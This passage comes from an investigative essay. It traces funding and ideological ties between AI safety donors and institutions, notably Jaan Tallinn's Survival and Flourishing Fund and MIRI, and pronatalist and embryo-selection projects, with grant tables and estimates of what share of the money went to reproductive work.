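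*Attend the 2026 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, June 16–18, Berkeley* (2026) advertised a second meeting at Lighthaven, with experts on embryo editing, in vitro gametogenesis, artificial wombs and regulation. Web searches in December 2026 found no account of the meeting. The announcement appealed directly to rationalists and effective altruists, praising them for recognizing what is important before others do and then funding it. Benson-Tilsen is therefore recruiting from the communities where much of AI safety began. Neither the announcement nor Undark's account names an AI safety institution as a host, sponsor or speaker's employer. Lighthaven belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, and its use as the venue shows that the organizers have contact with rationalists and that the rationalists tolerate the subject.

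### Hsu's "long-term eugenics program"

Hsu has used the word "eugenic", which Benson-Tilsen rejects, to describe some rationalists' plans. Elinson (2025), in *Silicon Valley Has Best Genes for Embryos*, quotes him saying that "some of these guys are committed to a long-term eugenics program", in which smarter humans make AI safe. Hsu knows these people and has no obvious wish to discredit them, since he spoke at their summit and co-founded a company that sells embryo tests. His remark is therefore good evidence that some rationalists have this aim, but he named nobody and didn't say how many he meant.

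Benson-Tilsen says his vision is "deeply opposed to eugenics". He objects to paying certain kinds of people to have children or not to have them, and he usually avoids the word "enhancement" because it seems to assume one standard of what is better. In the 2026 announcement he wrote that the field of reprogenetics exists for children and their parents and is not for "anything about AGI". He argued that society has no right to make people's reproductive choices serve its own purposes, and that people who join the field because they fear AI must keep that motive separate and put the field's purpose first. Elsewhere he calls this separation a "motivational firewall".

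He is right to set up the firewall in advance, because someone who believes that everybody's survival depends on the birth of geniuses has a powerful reason to pressure parents. But his own aim, stated in the same announcement, is "giving humanity more brainpower" through the genes that parents choose. By the broad definition used here, that is liberal eugenics. It isn't pronatalism, because his plan requires some extremely able people but gives no one a reason to have a larger family.

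Effective altruists on the EA Forum were mostly wary when Benson-Tilsen proposed intelligence amplification as a new cause. One member wrote that repeated discussions of eugenics damaged the movement's work in poor countries and drove away people from racial groups that eugenics had harmed, and was tired of "having to write this comment every 6 months". Another doubted that good intentions would help, because the inventors of a technology don't decide how others use it. This member expected a nation that enhanced its children to treat a neighbour that didn't as inferior. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct class, and that the technology should become cheap and legal for everyone. When Mother Jones asked what would stop billionaires from hijacking it, he paused for a long time and said he hadn't thought about it much.

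A third member observed that removing lead from people's surroundings raises IQ for less than a dollar per point. Benson-Tilsen called that a fantastic intervention but said humanity particularly needs more "very very smart people". His argument about AI depends on a few people who are smarter than anyone alive, rather than on the small improvement that lead removal brings to millions of children.

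### Bootstrap Bio

Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan made a similar argument in a widely read 2023 essay on LessWrong. They wrote that everyone's lives depend on whether "a few hundred engineers and mathematicians" can learn to control the machines that others are building, and that very few people have the intellect for the job. They later founded Bootstrap Bio, a company that aims to edit human embryos. On its website, the company promised to make genetic technology as ordinary as eyeglasses and asked why "only the smart" should have "smart genes". According to Undark, Denecke said on a podcast that the company was considering trials of gene editing on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules for clinical studies.

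Malcolm and Simone Collins, the best-known pronatalists in America, were among the company's early investors, Mother Jones reported. The company's founders justified the project by the danger from AI, and Malcolm Collins reasons in much the same way. He told the magazine that either human intelligence improves significantly or humanity is finished, and that machines are now "putting a gun" to people and telling them to prove their worth. Unlike Benson-Tilsen, he also complains that the most brilliant people are choosing careers over children.

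Bootstrap Bio, a biotechnology company, was a real but short-lived link between pronatalists and people worried about AI. The two groups could agree on a technology, but Denecke told Mother Jones that the company had ceased operations because it ran out of funding. Neither Mother Jones nor Undark describes its founders as having worked for an AI safety institution.

### What MIRI endorses and what it works on

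MIRI's leaders accept the central idea of Benson-Tilsen's project. In a footnote to its strategy update, MIRI (2024) says that Yudkowsky and Soares both think humanity should stop attempting technical alignment at its present level of ability, and should instead pursue cognitive enhancement and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. The example given is uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, which involves no choice about anyone's birth. On Twitter, Yudkowsky wrote that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not get the present civilisation to alignment without "intelligence augmentation first".

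The book supplement, which MIRI's communications team assembled, goes further. It calls human enhancement the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown of AI development, and says the idea deserves "a lot more investment and exploration". It says humanity should approach "genetically engineered supergeniuses" carefully. It also invites biotechnologists, funders and policymakers to get in touch, and offers to introduce them to one another. Critics are therefore correct that an AI safety institution is publicly promoting human enhancement, including by genetic means.

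Critics should also report MIRI's caveats about enhancement. MIRI says that it may not work and that it would not help if an AI breakthrough came "in 2028 or 2032". It tells readers who dislike the idea that they can still work with MIRI to stop AI, and that the debate over whether to ban or subsidise enhancement can wait until the immediate danger is over. The page contains no proposals about birth rates or about which couples should have children.

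Its programme also looks quite different from Benson-Tilsen's. The strategy update sets three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication, and research that includes technical alignment. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names communication and policy change as the top priority. In its appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) described a book, public appearances and conversations with policymakers. Commenters on the 2024 update noticed that enhancement was not among the three objectives, and one asked what was preventing MIRI from making "massive investments into human intelligence augmentation", when proposals were ready and other funders were ignoring them. MIRI's only known research on the subject remains the preprint that Shulman co-wrote while he worked there.

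Clearer Thinking introduced its interview with Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, by asking what germline engineering, along with nuclear and chemical weapons, can teach about holding a technology back. The United States and many other countries prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos. These bans are an encouraging precedent for people who want to stop AI, but for Benson-Tilsen they are one of the main obstacles to human genetic enhancement.

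The large AI companies' safety teams show no sign of a similar interest. Arb Research's review lists teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that test models for dangerous abilities, study their internal workings, train them to behave well or guard against misuse. None of the listed teams or published agendas concerns human genetics. The review defines AI safety as technical work on AI systems, so it might omit a genetics project run elsewhere in a company, and it doesn't cover job advertisements. But a safety team pursuing Benson-Tilsen's plan would need biologists and laboratories, and the papers listed for these companies are all about AI models.

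## Who funds both AI safety and reproductive projects

Benson-Tilsen's plan would need funding for biologists and laboratories. The best place to look for a donor who supports both AI safety and reproductive projects is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes a table of the grants it has recommended since 2019. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mostly organises applications and advice for donors, who decide where their own money goes. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

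All seven independent institutions in the comparison used here appear in the fund's table:

| Institution | Total recommended since 2019 | Latest round |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $6.3 million | 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | $4.2 million | 2026 |
| METR | $3.0 million | 2026 |
| GovAI | $2.6 million | 2026 |
| MIRI | $2.5 million | 2025 |
| Redwood Research | $2.4 million | 2023 |
| Apollo Research | $1.2 million | 2026 |

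These sums leave out projects that an institution merely hosts, but include matching pledges, which the donor pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. A few of the grants came partly or wholly from other donors. The fund recommended another $3.2 million in 2023 for the team at the Alignment Research Center that METR grew out of. Tallinn is therefore an important donor to AI safety, and if he also had a programme for improving human heredity, critics would have good reason to ask what else he was funding.

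### How assessors recommend grants

For each round, the fund recruits a panel of assessors, called Recommenders. Each assessor estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, then revises the estimates after discussing them with the others. The donor states how much he wants to defer to each assessor. A computer program uses these figures to simulate the assessors spending the money, and the donor can then adjust the amounts. Tallinn publishes his priorities to guide the panel, but assessors sometimes support applications outside them.

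The method favours grants "that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over grants that everybody mildly likes. If a donor with $10 million to give trusts six Recommenders equally, each in effect controls about $1.7 million, and one enthusiast could give a charity $500,000 even if the other five thought it worthless.

A recommendation is therefore weak evidence about the panel as a whole. It is better evidence about Tallinn, who can change the result, though he may have approved a grant only because he trusted the person who wanted it.

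### The grant to Pronatalist.org

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) confirms the reported grant to the Collinses' group. It lists $482,000 from Tallinn for general support of Pronatalist.org, payable to the Pragmatist Foundation. The grant was the sixth-largest of 28 in that round, slightly smaller than FAR AI's and slightly larger than the one to the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organisation. Assessors can publicly disown a recommendation they dislike, and none did.

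Three of the six assessors agreed to be named, and one of them, Scott Garrabrant, was a mathematician at MIRI. The announcement doesn't show which assessor favoured the grant, so it isn't evidence that Garrabrant or MIRI did.

The grant also makes it very likely that Tallinn is the Estonian billionaire whom Bingamon and Thompson left unnamed. They dated his support to 2021, but the fund's table lists no grants to the group before the second half of 2022. He may have given privately first, or they may have had the date slightly wrong.

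Tallinn's half-million-dollar grant to Pronatalist.org is the clearest financial link between AI safety and selective pronatalism. He didn't restrict how the money could be used, and the couple who received it had chosen embryos partly for predicted intelligence. The grant was large for a small advocacy group, but the table lists no second grant to Pronatalist.org in the rounds from 2023 to 2026, although the fund recommended more money in each of those years than in 2022.

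### Two grants for making eggs

Two later grants for reproductive biology have attracted less attention from critics. In the first half of 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $700,000 for the "Church Lab Meiosis Team", according to its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). The team was part of the laboratory of George Church, the Harvard geneticist who later spoke at the Reproductive Frontiers Summit. Meiosis is the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes to produce eggs and sperm. Starting it reliably in a dish is one of the hardest parts of making eggs from other cells.

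Ovelle Bio, a start-up that aims to grow human eggs from stem cells, also did receive the reported $667,000 in 2025. Its work continues research from Church's laboratory.

Neither project sells embryo selection. Eggs grown from stem cells could help women who have lost their own to age or cancer treatment, and a donor could fund the research for that reason alone. They would also remove one of the main limits on selection, the small number of embryos a couple can get from a round of IVF. With a polygenic score that explains 16 per cent of the variance in IQ, choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 6.5 points on average, and choosing the best of a hundred would gain about 10.6. If scientists could also turn embryos' cells into new eggs and sperm, they could attempt the repeated selection that Shulman and Bostrom described.

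The fund gives the purpose of both grants as "general support", so the announcements don't show whether the assessors wanted to treat infertility or increase intelligence. Benson-Tilsen's interest in the same techniques makes it plausible that at least some of them wanted to increase intelligence.

The Ovelle grant divided the assessors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks each grant down by panel. The main panel recommended $559,000 for Ovelle, and the other $108,000 came from a simulated assessor that averages everybody's estimates. Two smaller panels, specialising in fairness and freedom, recommended nothing. At least two assessors publicly disowned the grant. Only one other recommendation in the round, $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology, drew any public objection.

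Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, two leaders of the AI safety institution MIRI, sat on the six-member main panel that supplied most of Ovelle's grant. MIRI had published its case for human enhancement by the end of that year, so it would not be surprising if one of them had supported the company. But the fund doesn't reveal how members voted, and the two could equally have been among the objectors.

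### The Institute for Family Studies

In the 2026 main round, Tallinn alone gave $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank whose demographer Lyman Stone spoke at the second Natal Conference. The institute is pronatalist in the ordinary sense that it wants more marriages and more births. Its proposals, such as baby bonuses, would help families regardless of their genes or test scores.

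A second grant suggests why people who fear AI might be interested in the Institute for Family Studies. *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), a notice the Future of Life Institute published in July, announces $550,000 for "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", a project meant to steer AI development so that it protects people and families. The funder also praises the think tank for research that commands respect "from across the ideological spectrum".

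In this case, an organisation devoted largely to the dangers of AI is directly paying a pronatalist one, but for work on AI policy. This is most likely because campaigners want social conservatives as allies in the argument over regulation, and a think tank that already worries about what technology does to children is an obvious partner. Tallinn's own $295,000 has no such restriction, so the institute could spend it on work about birth rates. Critics can fairly count that money as funding for pronatalism, though not for genetic selection.

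The Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen founded, does not appear in the table. Its fundraising appeal, *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, directs small donors to Manifund, an online funding platform, and invites anyone considering more than $20,000 to think about funding the science itself. It thanks "very generous donors" for covering the project's minimum budget but doesn't name them. The fund once gave Manifund $90,000 for general support, but that doesn't make Tallinn a donor to every project that raises money there. He or any other wealthy person could have given to the Berkeley Genomics Project privately.

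### What share of the money this is

The share depends on what counts as a reproductive grant. A narrow count includes Pronatalist.org, Church's team and Ovelle, which either promote selective pronatalism or develop techniques that would make selection more powerful. Together they received $1.85 million. A broad count adds the Institute for Family Studies, which brings the total to $2.14 million.

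The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives totals for most rounds, and the fund's main page lists $63.64 million for the 2026 main round. All the rounds together total about $211 million.

| Round | Total | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | $10 million | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| First half of 2023 | $21 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | 1.9% | 1.9% |
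| 2026 main round | $63.6 million | 0% | 0.5% |
| All rounds since 2019 | About $211 million | 0.9% | 1.0% |

No other round has a recipient whose name identifies it as pronatalist or reproductive, but names can mislead. In the second half of 2022 the fund also recommended $345,000 for an organisation called Whylome, whose name suggests work on genomes, though the table doesn't describe what it does. Including it would raise the overall share to 1.2 per cent and the share for that round to just over 8 per cent. A separate committee made about $16.6 million of grants in 2024, none of them recognisably reproductive. Including those would lower the overall share by about a tenth of a percentage point, with or without Whylome.

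With or without these adjustments, about 1% of the money went to pronatalism or reproductive technology. The seven AI safety institutions listed above received about ten times as much as the four reproductive recipients combined.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an independent analysis, gives a similar picture of the 2025 round. It sorts 89 recipients based on their websites and estimates that about $29.4 million went to AI, $2.6 million to protection against pandemics and other biological dangers, and $2.1 million to everything else, from fertility and longevity to forecasting and mathematics. Ovelle received nearly a third of that last amount. The analysis also suggests that the fund's grants have become less varied as AI has advanced, which would help explain why the reproductive share has fallen from round to round.

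Lightcone Infrastructure, counted separately here, runs LessWrong and owns Lighthaven, where the Reproductive Frontiers Summit met. The fund has recommended $11.45 million for Lightcone by name and, before that, $1.75 million for LessWrong. The total, $13.2 million, is almost 6 per cent of all the funding it has recommended, including the 2024 committee's grants. More than $3 million of the $13.2 million came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz in 2026.

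The broad count should exclude the $13 million for Lightcone because most of what people write and discuss on its forum and at its venue has nothing to do with embryos. Including it would make the reproductive share about seven times as large. The money did help keep open a place where people who want to select embryos can meet and publish, so it is fair to say that Tallinn and Moskovitz support the community where embryo selection has found followers.

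### A grant round for human enhancement

The share has been falling but could soon rise again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced three themed rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement and empowerment". It expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million of Tallinn's money in the enhancement round and to announce the recipients by the end of November. Web searches in early December 2026 found no announcement.

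This round is better evidence of a deliberate interest than any of the grants. Ovelle may have needed only one enthusiastic assessor, but somebody designed a whole round devoted to enhancement, and Tallinn agreed to pay for it. The organisers justify it by warning that AI could replace the human species entirely and arguing that enhancement, especially of intelligence, offers another way for people "to keep pace with AI". They want to support research on the technology and philosophical work on how people should use it.

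The announcement compares enhancement to clothing, antibiotics and eyeglasses, which people use on themselves. The comparison fits a brain implant or a drug for adults, but not embryo selection, where parents decide and the child lives with the result. Genetic enhancement would also be a slow way to keep pace, since the children have to grow up first.

Even so, some of the money may well go to genetics. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, Benson-Tilsen, one of several assessors, describes the projects he would like to see. He favours genetic approaches, and the relevant sciences he lists include culturing reproductive cells, engineering whole chromosomes and the statistics of genetic prediction. He is also open to paying for conferences, fundraising and public advocacy. He does not have the final say over the grants.

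The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Supplemental Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment Application* asks how each organisation plans to distribute any enhancement equitably, for example by consulting disability advocates or setting quotas for particular communities. Asking is better than ignoring the problem, but applicants doing early research can promise wide access without having any power over what a clinic charges 20 years later.

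If the round paid out $4 million and all of it went to genetics, it would more than double what the fund has spent on the narrow group so far. The overall share would still be under 3 per cent. But critics would be right to say that an AI safety donor is financing human genetic enhancement, and the earlier grants could no longer be dismissed as oddities.

### Investors with interests on both sides

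Other wealthy technologists have put money into AI and reproduction, but usually at different times or in different roles. Most of their reproductive projects are businesses, whose investors hope to profit and may have no wish to change the population.

Peter Thiel began supporting MIRI in 2006, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. He and his foundation gave it well over a million dollars before the support ended in the 2010s. His venture firm, Founders Fund, later invested in Nucleus, which sells embryo predictions that include IQ. Thiel had turned against AI safety before that investment and before embryo screening for IQ came on the market. In lectures in 2025, he warned that people who want to stop technology, Yudkowsky among them, resemble the Antichrist.

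Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, both invested in Preventive. The company announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether human embryos can be edited safely. Altman invested personally, and he oversees OpenAI's safety team as chief executive, not as a donor. The link between AI safety and reproductive projects would be stronger if OpenAI itself had invested in Preventive or asked its safety researchers to help. Armstrong is known for funding cryptocurrency and longevity ventures, not AI safety, so his stake does not support such a link.

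Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given a great deal to AI safety. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper and gave MIRI several million dollars. He has reportedly invested in Orchid, which screens embryos for disease and says it does not offer IQ scores. In 2022 he also argued publicly that artificial wombs could relieve women of the burdens of pregnancy. He has continued to write about dangers from AI, so in his case the two interests overlap in time. But wanting to spare children disease and women difficult pregnancies is not selective pronatalism.

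Buterin's gift supplied most of the Future of Life Institute's wealth, so some of the $550,000 for "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" probably began as his cryptocurrency. Such an indirect link is weak evidence of his opinion of marriage.

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, and helped found and fund OpenAI as a non-profit. His foundation later gave $10 million to a population research group at the University of Texas led by Dean Spears, who argues for more people without favouring any particular kind. In 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and started his own AI company. He campaigns harder for more births than the other wealthy people considered here, but he does not seem to have become a regular donor to AI safety research, and most of his money for AI now goes into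 building it.

Moskovitz is at least as important to AI safety as Tallinn. He is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has been the field's largest philanthropic supporter. When he joined Tallinn in the 2026 main round, he gave about $1.2 million to the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and $740,000 to Less Death, which both aim to extend human life. He is evidently willing to fund transhumanist causes, but he gave nothing in that round to the Institute for Family Studies or any other pronatalist group. One round is a small sample, and Coefficient Giving has also funded a good deal of basic biology through its own programmes. Any research on eggs or embryos among those grants would not appear in Tallinn's table.

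### What a shared donor can show

Organizations that receive money from Tallinn can have little in common. In 2024 he gave $75,000 to FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, where Timnit Gebru and her colleagues had presented their best-known criticism of large language models in 2021. He also gave $1 million to the foundation behind the messaging service Signal and $300,000 to the statistics website Our World in Data. If taking Tallinn's money connected METR to the Collinses, it would also connect the Collinses to FAccT, a leading forum for critics of the AI industry.

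The recipients of one round don't choose one another, either. An applicant normally learns who else received money when the fund publishes the list. METR had no say over the grant to the Institute for Family Studies.

A donor can still influence an institution without giving orders. An institution that relies on one donor may avoid criticising his other interests or hire people whose views he is likely to share. The danger is greatest when a donor supplies much of the budget and renews his support every year, and smaller when an organisation has many donors. Matching pledges reduce it somewhat because they reward recipients for finding other supporters. MIRI's $1.6 million in 2025 came largely in this form.

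Tallinn's grants to Pronatalist.org and Church's team do not appear to have drawn AI safety institutions towards genetics. MIRI is the only such institution known to promote enhancement, and its interest is much older than the grants, since Shulman was writing about embryo selection there by 2013. Influence may also run from MIRI to Tallinn. He has said that reading Yudkowsky first persuaded him to take the dangers of AI seriously, and people close to MIRI have since helped decide where his money goes.

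The enhancement round could change this by offering money for a specific kind of work. AI safety researchers with ideas about human intelligence used to have few places to apply for funding. Now they can apply to this round, whose donor already supports AI safety.
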